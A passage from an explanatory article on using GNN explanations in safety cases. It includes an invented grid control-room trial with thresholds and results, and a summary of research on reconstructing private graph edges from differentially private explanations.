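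*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives a more formal reason to value understandable models. It assesses safety by a model's maximum deviation, the largest difference between its output and that of a trusted reference model over a set of inputs. Maximum deviation is easier to compute when the model has a simple, interpretable structure. A post-hoc explanation of an ordinary GNN does not provide this benefit, because it leaves the model's structure unchanged.

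*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety argument but cannot assure safety by themselves. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, support using explanations in certification but caution that they can create a false sense of understanding, so the explanations need testing too. A sensible rule is that the system should remain acceptably safe without any explanations. Explanations can then improve the system without the safety case depending on them.

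### An invented case: faulty readings in a control room

In this invented case, a grid company uses a GNN that raises an alarm when the predicted probability of an overload within ten minutes exceeds 0.50. An explanation method marks one line as the main reason for each alarm. The company wants to show operators these explanations because a faulty load reading sometimes causes a false alarm, and they could then check the marked line's meter.

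The proposed claim is that explanations help operators recognise alarms caused by faulty readings, without slowing them down or leading them to dismiss genuine alarms more often. The company sets its thresholds before collecting the evidence. In the trial, 24 operators each respond to 40 replayed alarms, ten of them caused by faulty readings. Half of the alarms come with explanations.

| What the company must show | Threshold | Result |
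|---|---|---|
| Resetting the marked line lowers the probability more than resetting any other nearby line | At most 8 failures in 300 randomly chosen alarms | 5 failures: met |
| Operators recognise more faulty readings | Increase of at least 10 percentage points, allowing for chance | 54 of 120 without explanations, 84 of 120 with them: met |
| Operators do not dismiss more genuine alarms | Any increase is below 2 points, allowing for chance | 14 of 360 without explanations, 18 of 360 with them: not met |
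| Operators decide in time | 95% of decisions within 60 seconds | 52 seconds: met |

With at most 8 failures in 300, the company can be 95% confident that the explanation marks the right line in more than 95% of alarms. For the third result, the trial has not shown that the increase is below 2 points. The measured increase was 1.1 points, but with so few dismissals, the true increase could be as high as 3.6.

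The company therefore narrows the claim. Operators may use the explanation to decide which meter to check, but they may not dismiss an alarm because of it. The alarm stays active until a second meter or the physics simulation shows there is no danger.

The software also checks every explanation before displaying it, by resetting the marked line to its usual load and running the GNN again. If the probability falls below 0.50, as it did in the Northfield example, the software displays the explanation. If the probability stays at 0.50 or above, for example falling only from 0.83 to 0.71, the software displays "No checked explanation available" instead.

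The operator then treats the alarm as genuine and runs the simulation. If the simulation gives no result within three minutes, the operator starts the standard procedure for an overload at that substation. A failed check is no reason to doubt the alarm, because several lines may have caused it together. The software logs each failure, and if more than 10% of explanations fail in a month, engineers switch the explanations off and investigate whether the grid or the model has changed.

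### When explanations reveal the graph

The safety case should also specify who may receive the explanations, because they can expose confidential connections. A drawing of the important edges reveals those edges directly. Scores for node features can reveal edges indirectly, since connected nodes often have related explanations.

A common defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before release. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise and stronger protection. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra, 2026) tests whether an attacker can recover the hidden graph despite the noise. The attack, PRIVX, uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise step by step) to reconstruct the edges from the noisy feature scores.

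AUC measures the attack's success as the chance that it ranks a real edge above a pair of nodes with no edge, so random guessing gives 0.5. At ε = 5, the attack scored above 0.7 on five of seven benchmark graphs. On the citation graph CiteSeer, it reached 0.897 using explanations from GNNExplainer. On a graph of Amazon ratings, its best result was 0.622.

GNNExplainer and a similar method, GraphLIME, generally leaked more information than gradients on graphs where neighbours usually belong to the same class, but gradients could leak more on IMDB, a film graph where neighbours usually belong to different classes. Sahoo and colleagues advise using gradients for the first kind of graph and an ε of 0.5 or less for meaningful protection. With the standard method of adding noise, lowering ε from 5 to 0.5 makes the noise ten times as large, so the user trial should test the noisy explanations rather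 than the originals.

The benchmarks did not include a power grid or a hospital, and the attack needs explanations for many nodes. Engineers in a control room already know the grid, so explanations reveal nothing new about it to them. The risk is greater if a company publishes explanations or lets outsiders request them in bulk. In a hospital network where edges join patients who shared a room, someone who collected enough explanations might work out which patients had been together. The hospital should limit how many explanations one person can request, and run a reconstruction attack on its own data before it releases any explanations.
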